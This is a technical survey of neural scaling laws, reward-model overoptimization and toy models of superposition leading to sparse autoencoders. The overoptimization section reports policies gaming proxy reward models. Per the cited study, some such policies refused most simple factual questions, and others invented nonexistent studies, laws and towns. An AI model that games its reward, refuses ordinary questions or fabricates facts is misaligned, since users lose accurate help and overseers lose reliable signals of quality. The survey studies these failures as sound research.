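| Also shortening the warmup for small models | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.497 | 0.997 |

Kaplan and colleagues originally got an exponent of 0.88, and 0.73 after a correction for batch size. The learning-rate decay schedule made little difference. The other changes all concern small models. Leaving the output layer out of the count misses about 10% of the computation in the larger models and about 90% in the smallest. The learning-rate warmup lasted 1.6 billion tokens, longer than some small models should have trained in total. Small models needed extra text to get through it, so the best model for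 a small budget looked smaller than it was. This made the best size appear to grow faster with the budget.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute more of the discrepancy to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters, which make up a large share of a small model. When Pearce and Song rewrote Hoffmann's formula without these parameters and applied it to models of the sizes that Kaplan had used, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. Without the embedding parameters, the curve bends instead of following a power law, and Kaplan and colleagues had fitted a straight line to part of it. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, also reproduced most of the discrepancy in two-layer transformers by changing only what they counted. They suggest that the other causes may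 matter more in deeper networks.

Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of their parameter count because models of different depths then fell on a single curve. They had no theory of which parameters should count, so they went by how neat the fit was. But neatness was a poor guide, since the setup in the table with the most misleading exponent also has the highest R². With an account of why the law holds, they might have known which quantity to put on the axis and at what size the curve would straighten out.

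Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their laws conflict when extrapolated. Beyond roughly a trillion parameters, the law for computation predicts a lower loss than the law for data allows, so at least one of them must fail by that point. They conjectured that the crossing might mark where a model has learned everything it can from text. In hindsight, a simpler explanation is that they had underestimated how much data large models need.

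However, researchers found and corrected these errors by running more experiments, without any derivation. The fitted-law standard is supposed to work this way, though the correction took years and many large models. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed Hoffmann's analysis in various ways and found that its advice held up. But *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about the formula, training and fitting can change a paper's conclusions, and that researchers often don't report those choices.

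### Proposed explanations

Theorists have several explanations for the power law, and a short argument leads from each of them to an exponent.

Sharma and Kaplan proposed in 2020 that the exponent depends on the dimension of the data. If the data lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface inside the much larger space of possible inputs, a network with N parameters can divide this surface into about N patches, each about N^(−1/d) wide, and fit a flat piece to each patch. The error of a flat piece grows as the square of the width, and the loss grows as the square of the error, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d).

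An exponent of 0.348 then implies about 11 dimensions, and Kaplan's 0.076 implies 53. The exponents differ so much partly because Kaplan's formula has no E. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving E out nearly halved the exponent for the Pythia models, so testing the explanation requires first deciding how to fit the exponent. They also point out that text consists of discrete tokens, which don't form any obvious surface.

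Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a model learns many separate skills, and that the frequency with which these are needed in text follows a power law, with the k-th most common skill having a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a). If a network with N parameters can hold a number of skills proportional to N, and it learns the most common ones, the skills it lacks contribute a loss proportional to N^(−a). If learning a skill also requires a certain number of examples, the same reasoning gives an exponent of a/(1 + a) for data.

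The data exponent should therefore be the smaller of the two. With a = 0.348, it should be 0.26. The published value was 0.28, which is close, but the refit gives 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02. Besiroglu and colleagues mention this theory as an example of interest in the published constants. So a mistake in a fitting program made at least the simplest version of the theory look better than it should have.

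Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that the cause is superposition, which makes the directions of different features overlap. In a space with m dimensions, the squared overlap between two typical directions is about 1/m. If this overlap causes most of the avoidable loss, that loss falls as 1/m even if the features' frequencies do not follow a power law. When engineers increase depth in proportion to width, the number of parameters grows as m³, so the exponent for size is 1/3, which is within one standard error of the refit's estimate.

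The result is attractive, but it came after the measurements it explains. It also gives width a special role that is hard to find in those measurements. Kaplan and colleagues compared a network with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 to one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. The result implies that the first network's avoidable loss should have been less than half the second's, but their total losses were within 3% of each other, so width can't be the whole explanation.

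Many other theories trace the power law in the loss to power laws in the data. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) solves a simplified model in which this happens. The model also predicts that the loss stops improving where the power law in the data ends.

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether power laws in the loss require power laws in the data. They generated random walks on a network of about 8,000 points with 50,000 random links. Neither the links nor the walks follow a power law. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next point, and the loss still followed power laws, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for dataset size. These fitted much better than exponential curves. Power laws in the data may still influence the exponents for language, but a power law in the loss is not evidence that the data contain one.

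The exponent for data is also surprising, because the transformers improved more slowly with data than simple counting would have. The obvious way to learn a random walk is to count how often each point follows each of the others, and the excess loss of this method falls as 1/D, an exponent of 1.

### Deriving the exponents from text

Simon and colleagues consider the prediction of exponents from first principles to be the decisive test for any theory of scaling laws. They cite one recent attempt as progress. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict how fast the loss falls with the amount of training text when model size and computation are not the bottleneck. They use two properties of the text:

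- The uncertainty about the next token shrinks as a reader sees more of the preceding text. With n previous tokens, the uncertainty that more context could still remove is proportional to n^(−γ).
- Tokens that are further apart are less strongly correlated. At a distance of n tokens, the strongest correlation is proportional to n^(−κ).

In a sample of D tokens, random noise in a measured correlation is about 1/√D. A model can learn to use a token n places back only if the correlation at that distance exceeds the noise, so n^(−κ) must be greater than D^(−1/2). The furthest useful distance is therefore proportional to D^(1/(2κ)). Substituting this for n in the first property gives an avoidable loss proportional to D^(−γ/(2κ)), with an exponent that needs no further fitting.

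Cagnetta and colleagues tested this on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For TinyStories, γ was 0.325 and κ was 0.88, which predicts an exponent of 0.185. For WikiText, the values were 0.265 and 0.94, which predicts 0.141. The next table compares the predictions, plus or minus one standard error, with 95% intervals for the measured exponents. The measured exponent depends somewhat on how much of the curve one fits.

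| Text | Predicted | Measured, first 5 points | Measured, longest fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.172–0.198 | 0.177–0.195 | 0.149–0.175 (12 points) |
| WikiText | 0.116–0.166 | 0.132–0.155 | 0.147–0.161 (8 points) |

This is a good match. The theory also predicts that the learning curves for different context lengths will fall on a single curve after rescaling by γ and κ, and they nearly do.

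Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models, because long passages rarely repeat and so γ can't be measured by counting. The prediction therefore can't be made before anyone trains a model. It still isn't circular, because γ describes how one model's loss depends on context, while the exponent describes how loss changes with the amount of training text. The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever context it can, which they expect to be false for shallow networks. They fitted the exponents in the table to the loss itself, without subtracting an E, a practice that Barkeshli and colleagues criticize. The useful context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens long, while commercial models can use more than 100,000.

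Barkeshli and colleagues studied how the exponents change with the complexity of the language, rather than trying to predict them in advance. They trained two-layer transformers on text in which each token depended only on the one before, on text generated by small transformers, and on real text. The exponent for model size fell from 0.98 for the simplest text to about 0.5 for real text, while the exponent for data stayed around 0.5.

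They also found some evidence that the data alone don't determine the scaling exponent. On real text, the exponent for model size was about 0.5 with muP, a scaling rule for wide networks, compared with 0.35 in the standard setup. They call this evidence preliminary, and the two experiments differed in other ways. If the evidence holds up, no theory based only on the statistics of text can predict that exponent.

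### Where the laws fail

Even for the loss, Hoffmann's formula is only approximate. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted separate curves to the Chinchilla data for each model size and found that β ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, though the formula treats it as a constant. The separate curves had about a sixth of the formula's squared error, partly because they had many more constants. Barkeshli and colleagues recommend replacing the formula with a small neural network fitted to the same measurements, which predicts better but explains even less. The choice hardly affects the advice on model size, because both methods give an exponent near 0.5.

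*Skaling* (2026) offers another formula, which mostly predicts better than Hoffmann's. In one comparison, its error on the most distant extrapolations was 1.57, against 9.82 for Hoffmann's formula, but in another the two were close, at 2.32 and 2.46. Formulas that give similar predictions for the measured models can therefore give different predictions for much larger ones. Hoffmann's formula also fails for models trained on very little text for their size. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five such models, with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, because some had losses up to 70% higher than models with similar budgets.

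A more serious problem is that the formula predicts only a model's loss, while people care about what the model can do. With the refitted constants, it predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. No one would infer from that difference of 0.03 that Chinchilla scores seven points higher than Gopher on MMLU.

Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in the loss could hide abrupt changes in ability. For example, suppose a task requires 20 correct tokens in a row and errors are independent. A model that gets 80% of tokens right succeeds about 1% of the time. The success rate rises to 12% at 90% accuracy per token, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%. Someone who tested only a model with 80% accuracy might conclude that the task was out of reach.

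In this example, accuracy on single tokens could be used to predict success, but other tasks are less predictable. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted the model's success on part of a programming test. But on a task that involved judging a bet by its odds instead of its outcome, larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

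### Forecasts and compute thresholds

Scaling laws matter to AI safety mainly because they gave researchers a quantitative reason to expect larger models to keep improving. Kaplan and colleagues found no sign of the trends leveling off in their data, so safety researchers could plan for much more capable models before anyone had built them. This is the kind of warning that safety credit requires, although it concerned progress in general and did not identify any particular danger.

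Regulators use computation in a similar way. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, about 17 times as many as Chinchilla used. Computation is a convenient measure because a company knows it before training starts, and scaling laws relate it to the model's loss.

But the laws don't support any particular threshold. With the refitted constants and the best division between size and data, the predicted loss is 1.91 at 10^25 operations and 1.88 at 10^26, and the curve has no kink to mark where models become dangerous. Models trained with the same amount of computation can also differ considerably in ability, as Gopher and Chinchilla did, and Hoffmann's formula leaves out the training that companies do after a model has learned to predict text. Scaling laws deserve some credit for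 the idea of a compute threshold, but the number comes from a judgment about which existing models were worrying.

### A trend without a derivation

Some forecasters avoid the step from loss to ability by fitting a curve to ability directly. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks and gives the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a newer and harder set of tasks.

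The fitted-law standard doesn't require a derivation, so a supporter who accepts scaling laws can't reject METR's trend for lacking one. But the trend must hold beyond the data that METR fitted. Growth has continued and still looks roughly exponential, but extending the seven-month doubling trend from March 2025 gives a horizon of about seven hours by November 2026. The change of tasks makes the comparison rough, but an error of almost a factor of four is too large to ignore. The law therefore failed with its original constant. The new doubling time may predict better, but it hasn't been tested yet.

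Hoffmann and colleagues made a riskier prediction, that a model a quarter of Gopher's size would outperform it. One of their methods based this on training runs that used at most about a two-hundredth of Gopher's computation. The smaller model did outperform Gopher. The constants in their formula later needed correcting, but their recommendation of about 20 tokens per parameter still held.

The two laws also describe different things. Hoffmann's formula relates a network's loss to quantities an engineer controls, while METR's trend is a regularity of the AI industry more than of neural networks. If every AI company stopped spending money tomorrow, a network with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of the same text would still have about the same loss. METR's trend would probably slow or stop, because the calendar date in it stands in for investment, computation, better algorithms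 and everything else that changes from year to year.

A supporter of the fitted-law standard could therefore admit scaling laws and exclude METR's trend by requiring a law to relate properties of the network, its data and its training. This would be sensible, but it goes beyond fit and extrapolation. Without this requirement, the standard has to admit any version of METR's trend that predicts well for long enough. Such a trend could also be more useful to safety researchers than the formula for loss, since it concerns what models can do and helps them estimate how much time they have.

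## A fitted law for over-optimizing a reward model

Scaling laws for loss describe how models improve as engineers add resources, while *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) fits a law to a failure. Developers train language models to score well with a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. This training improves the answers up to a point, after which the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. The law relates both the gain and the decline to how far training has moved the model from its starting point.

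### Training against an imperfect measure

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Developers usually assume that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer, so that people prefer an answer that scores 1 point higher 73% of the time. They then optimize the language model, called the policy, against the score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the user gets the one with the highest score, with no change to the weights.

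Searching for high scores turns up good answers, but also answers that the reward model overrates. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a small reward model scored a sponge highest, at 0.23. Among 100, it scored a confused sentence about a tornado highest, at 0.90. A much larger reward model gave the sponge 0.48 and the tornado −0.34. The fitted law describes averages over many prompts. Results for a single question are noisy, and in this example the best of 30,000 answers scored well with both models.

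Measuring the decline requires many judgments of true quality, and human judgments are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

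### Measuring how far the policy has moved

The horizontal axis of the law is based on KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. If P(x) is the probability that the optimized policy gives answer x, and Q(x) is the original policy's probability, then

KL = Σ P(x) log (P(x)/Q(x))

It is zero when the two policies are identical. A policy that drops half of the original's answers, by probability, and keeps the rest in proportion has a KL of log 2, or 0.69 nats. For best-of-n sampling, the usual formula is

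KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, the formula gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84. The law uses d, the square root of the KL, which here is about 1.35. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved under fairly mild assumptions that the formula is an upper limit on the true KL. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) constructs examples in which the true KL levels off while the formula keeps rising.

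### The two curves

Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to each method. R is the gain in average gold score over the original policy, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The first curve is a parabola with slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. Best-of-16 then gains 0.99. The gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples. It would fall back to zero at d = 5, but that would take about 200 billion samples, so nobody would get there by sampling.

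The second curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), which is much more sensitive to the constants. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL of 7.4 to one of 20. The same relative change in β raises the KL at the parabola's peak by only 56%. A small error in fitting the second formula can therefore cause a large error in the predicted stopping point. The formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it must be wrong near that point. Gao and colleagues tried a version without this flaw, but it extrapolated substantially worse.

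The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 and found that the formula still fit. But 60 times as many samples only raise d from 2.4 to 3.2, so the extrapolation was shorter than it sounds. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the constants to the early part of each run and predicted the rest, but they had chosen the formula after seeing the full runs.

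They also varied the setup:

| What they varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of the proxy | β falls smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of size. In reinforcement learning, one α fits all sizes |
| Comparisons used to train the proxy | More data give higher gold scores, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxy hardly beats chance. The constants follow no clean trend |
| Size of the policy (1.2 or 6 billion parameters) | The larger policy gains less, but both peak at almost the same KL |
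| KL penalty, which subtracts a multiple of KL from the reward | Training stops earlier on the same curve |

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods. It does give clean curves for each method on its own.

### Other training methods and newer models

Direct Preference Optimization and similar methods train the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three of them on summaries in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, with GPT-4 as the judge. Performance again rose and then fell. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted well, with half the error of a parabola in KL. But the best-of-n formula, a parabola in d, fitted about equally well, so the logarithm in the reinforcement learning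 formula may be only a convenient choice.

In the same experiments, models with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimized less than models with 1 billion, whereas Gao and colleagues had found that policy size made little difference. The two results are compatible because the policy in these methods also acts as its own reward model, so enlarging the policy is partly like enlarging the proxy reward model.

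Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used language models to judge creative writing. When the judge reasoned before giving its verdict, larger policies peaked sooner. A policy with 8 billion parameters peaked at about step 130 and one with 4 billion at about step 320, while smaller policies were still near their best when training ended around step 460. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, which concerned KL rather than training steps.

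Their main finding is harder to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' hypothesis, based on weak evidence, that proxies with equal loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well. The judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight comparisons they produced worse policies than judges that answered immediately. The gold model also answered immediately, which may have favored judges that did the same. A check with another judge was inconclusive, since it chose the policies trained by the immediate judges in 42 of 80 cases.

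With newer models and a KL penalty, the decline may hardly appear. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters against proxies of similar size. The gold score leveled off and then fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations, although 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in gold score. They attribute the small decline to the penalty. This fits the earlier finding that a penalty works like early stopping, since a run that stops near the top of the curve looks like a plateau. The decline was larger in a run with a weaker penalty than in those with stronger ones, but this was a single run, and its decline of 0.067 is within the range of the standard runs.

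The average stayed flat, but behavior changed greatly. Policies trained against one proxy left 67% or 98% of simple factual questions unanswered, depending on the policy, up from 10% and 21% before training. They typically explained how to look up the answer instead. Policies trained against another proxy answered nearly everything and made up details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in at least 97% of tests. The fitted law estimates how much quality a developer loses, but it has no term for these changes in behavior, which a safety team also needs to know about.

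Gao and colleagues expected the law to fail if models became able to deliberately manipulate the reward model. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of answers that the proxies overrated and found no text addressed to the grader, but their policies were small.

### What the derivations explain

Theorists can explain the rise. Suppose the original policy's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Shifting the whole distribution up by m costs a KL of m²/(2σ²), and no cheaper way of raising the average by m exists. Solving for m gives a maximum gain of

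σ√(2 KL)

which is proportional to d. Mroueh proved that this limit holds for any distribution whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trace the square root to a 2016 analysis of selection bias. Theorists therefore had the ingredients for this half of the law before anyone fitted it.

The decline in the gold score is harder to derive. Gao and colleagues proved that simple noise can't cause it. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the gold score rises half as much as the proxy score and never falls. They attributed the decline to the reward model's worse errors on answers unlike those in its training data. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's 2020 toy model, in which the proxy ignores some of the things people care about, had already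 produced similar curves.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked when a KL penalty prevents over-optimization. They wrote the proxy reward as true value plus error and found that the answer depends on how common extreme errors are. Suppose the errors are heavy-tailed, with a probability of 1/t² that an error exceeds t. An error above 1,000 then has a probability of one in a million. Such errors average 2,000, so a policy that raises their probability to 1% increases its average reward by about 20, at a KL of only 0.08. Errors above a million give the same gain if they occur in only one answer in 100,000, and the KL falls to 0.00015. A policy can therefore get an enormous reward while staying almost identical to the original and being no more useful. This fails with normally distributed errors, because larger errors become rare so quickly that using them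 to get the same gain requires more KL, not less.

They also proved that if the errors have light tails and are independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty lets true value grow without limit. Neither theorem gives a curve that peaks at a moderate KL. The two open reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, though one test was ambiguous. They think independence fails in practice. Together with the result on simple noise, this suggests that the observed decline comes from errors that grow as the policy moves away from familiar answers.

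Mroueh gets a decline from an assumption of this kind, that the proxy's overestimate grows at least in proportion to KL, with a factor δ. The upper bound on the true gain is then σ√(2 KL) − δ KL. In terms of d, that is d(√2 σ − δd), the same form as the law fitted to best-of-n. But the bound is for reinforcement learning, where the fitted law has a logarithm instead, and the two KL terms in the bound refer to different policies. For best-of-n, Mroueh assumes that the error never exceeds a fixed size, which does not imply an eventual decline.

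Aouad and colleagues account for the amount of training data, where Gao and colleagues had found no clean trend. They proved that with M comparisons and a KL of at most K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. Raising the KL above log M is therefore pointless, and ten times as many comparisons justify only 2.3 more nats of KL. They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the exact form is uncertain, because √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score and log M explained 99.0%. The square root fit better for larger proxies. The proxy in their proof makes the best possible use of its data, so its predictions are right on average and over-optimization never occurs. The theorem therefore explains why the gain is limited, but not why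 real policies get worse after reaching their peak.

No derivation yet explains why β shrinks with the logarithm of the proxy's size, or why the two methods should follow different formulas.

### Remedies and credit

Most of the remedies are older than the law. Developers were already using KL penalties by 2020, and some had noticed over-optimization in their own experiments. Companies were also collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model between rounds of training. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the effect of this retraining. If k rounds divide the distance d equally and the constants stay the same, the final gold score is βd log k higher than with one round.

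Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds and found that over-optimization shrank but did not disappear, with little improvement after the third. A logarithm predicts such diminishing gains. But the best results came from pooling all the comparisons and restarting the policy from its original weights each round, which violates both of the derivation's assumptions. Policies that continued from the previous round, as the derivation assumes, often failed to recover from earlier over-optimization.

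The law is more directly linked to combined reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used the gold-model setup and mislabeled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among people. They trained five proxies and used the lowest of the five scores, or lowered the average when the proxies disagreed. This eliminated over-optimization in best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, eliminating it also required a small KL penalty, a twentieth of what a single proxy needed. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that such ensembles still fail when all their members make the same mistake.

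The formula seems to have had less influence than the experiment behind it. To fit α and β, a developer needs true quality scores at several distances, and someone who has those scores can stop optimizing when the scores begin to fall. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning (2026)* illustrates over-optimization with a schematic curve and, without using the fitted constants, advises developers to check the final system against human judgments kept out of training.

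Gao and colleagues still deserve credit for advancing safety, because they gave researchers a way to cheaply reproduce a failure previously known from scattered reports. Coste and colleagues then used their method to develop a remedy. Supporters of the fitted-law standard can claim this as a success, but the credit belongs mainly to the gold-model experiment, which would have been just as useful if no simple formula had fitted the results.

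## Toy models of superposition and sparse autoencoders

The best example for the toy-network standard is *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which used a network with a single weight matrix to show how a network can store more features than it has dimensions. Less than two years later, researchers were using sparse autoencoders, which rest on the same idea, to read the internal activations of commercial language models. AI companies now use sparse autoencoders in safety investigations, and Chan had them in mind when he ranked toy models above the rest of deep learning theory. How much credit the toy network deserves depends on how much of the tool existed before it and how well the tool works.

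### Features as directions

Many units in a neural network respond to several unrelated things, which makes the network harder to interpret. Researchers call these units polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

One way around the problem is to stop looking at single units. A layer with m units turns each input into a list of m numbers, which is a point in m-dimensional space, and a feature is a direction in that space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, the layer's activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of these directions:

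h(x) ≈ f₁(x)w₁ + f₂(x)w₂ + …

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i, such as a text being in French, and fᵢ(x) measures how strongly that feature is present in the input. The classic evidence comes from numerical representations of words. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. If a layer has more features than that, some directions overlap, and reading off one feature also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference. Superposition means storing features in overlapping directions from which they can still be recovered. Polysemantic units, which respond to more than one feature, don't by themselves prove superposition, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of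 the field. If two features each align with a single unit, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each unit respond to both features, although the directions are still at right angles.

### Five features in two dimensions

In the toy network, the input x is a list of n numbers, and each number stands for one feature. It is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers and then tries to restore it:

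h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and b is a list of adjustable constants called biases. Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, so the entries of WᵀW are the overlaps between directions. Training minimizes the average of

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The researchers know the true features because they made them up, which is never the case in a language model.

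Without the ReLU, the network can do no better than keep the m most important features and drop the rest, however rare the features are. With the ReLU, even one dimension can hold two features if they point in opposite directions, because the sign of h shows which one is present. Shi and colleagues work through the case where each feature is either 0 or 1. The network makes a mistake only when both features are present and cancel out. If each is present with probability p, the average squared error is 2p², compared with p if the network keeps one feature and drops the other. When p is 10%, the error is 0.02 if the features share the dimension and 0.10 if one is dropped. When p is 1%, the errors are 0.0002 and 0.01.

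Elhage and colleagues found that five equally important features in two dimensions form a regular pentagon when each is present 5% of the time. Neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart, so they overlap by cos 72°, or about 0.31. The other pairs are 144 degrees apart, with an overlap of −0.81. Suppose one feature has the value 1 and the others are absent. With directions of length 1 and no bias, the five readings before the ReLU, going around the pentagon, are

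1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

The ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, which removes 87% of the squared interference. A small negative bias removes much of the rest. Suppose the bias is −0.2 and the directions are a little longer, so that every overlap grows by a fifth. The active feature still reads 1, and its neighbors now read 0.17. At half strength, the neighbors read zero, but the active feature reads 0.4 instead of 0.5. The bias therefore reduces interference in the neighbors but loses some accuracy on the active feature. It lowers the squared error, averaged over all strengths, from 0.064 to 0.018. Keeping two features perfectly and dropping the other three would give an error of 0.20.

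This works because the features rarely occur together. When each feature appears in 5% of inputs, about nine in ten of the inputs that contain any feature contain only one. When two features that aren't neighbors are both at full strength, the network misses them, outputting only 0.03 for each, and outputs 0.54 for the absent feature between them.

### Rarer features

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent 20 features of decreasing importance in five dimensions, to see how sparsity changes the features' arrangement. When every feature was always present, the networks kept only the five most important ones, at right angles to each other. As the features became rarer, the networks started to store the less important ones in opposite pairs. Eventually they paired the most important ones too, and then arranged features in other shapes.

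They then gave a network 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature received:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1. The values clustered at a few fractions, each of which belongs to a geometric shape:

| Arrangement | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|
| Tetrahedron, four features in three dimensions | 3/4 |
| Triangle, three in two | 2/3 |
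| Opposite pair, two in one | 1/2 |
| Pentagon, five in two | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism, eight in three | 3/8 |

The changes between arrangements are abrupt. For two features and one dimension, Elhage and colleagues derived a formula for the loss of each natural arrangement. The formulas cross at particular combinations of rarity and importance, and the trained networks changed their arrangement in much the same way. Experiments therefore confirmed a derived prediction, so the result also meets the physics-style standard.

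Even so, the paper missed a possible arrangement of features in a network with two weights. In a comment published with it, Tom McGrath reported an exact calculation for the version without a bias, which showed that two common and important features can point the same way, so that the network can't tell them apart. This suggests that "fully understood" is a demanding standard even for a very small network.

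### From the toy network to the autoencoder

Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to deal with superposition: train models that don't have it, find the overlapping directions after training, or combine the two. The first is easy in the toy network, where a penalty on the activations removes superposition but raises the loss.

Bricken and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on the toy network, tried to train language models without superposition and gave up. They even trained models in which only one unit could be active at a time. That rules out superposition, but the units were still polysemantic. They explain why with a single on-off unit and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the unit responds only to the first feature, the loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to the first two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The usual loss for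 language models thus rewards a unit for mixing features. The toy network didn't reveal this problem because it was trained on squared error, which doesn't necessarily reward mixing.

That left the option of finding the directions afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on the activations of the first. It takes an activation vector a and computes

c = ReLU(Ma + b)

â = Mᵀc

The matrix M has more rows than a has entries. Each row is a candidate feature direction of length 1, and the numbers in c, called latents, say how much of each direction to use. Training minimizes

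‖a − â‖² + α Σ|cₖ|

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes the total size of the latents, so that only a few are active for any input. The autoencoder is meant to recover the many sparse features that the toy network packs into a few dimensions.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders of this kind on two small Pythia models. They scored each latent by having a language model describe it from texts that activated it, then use the description to predict its activity on other texts. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. For the first five latents in one layer, it ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. In the early layers, the latents scored far better on average than directions found by older statistical methods. By layer 4 their average score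 was about the same as that of one of those methods, and in the final layer it was hardly better than that of any of them.

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a language model with one layer of 512 units. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and OpenAI did something similar with GPT-4.

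### How much of the tool was new

Almost every part of this method is older than the toy network. Neuroscientists and statisticians have studied how to write data as sparse sums of unknown directions since the 1990s, under the names sparse coding and dictionary learning. Elhage and colleagues called the search for directions a fairly standard problem of this type. They credited Arora and colleagues with the earlier suggestion that a word's vector may be a superposition of vectors for its different meanings. In 2021, a year before the toy network, Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to the internal activations of a transformer. The name is older too. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) cites Andrew Ng's 2011 lecture notes, titled "Sparse autoencoder".

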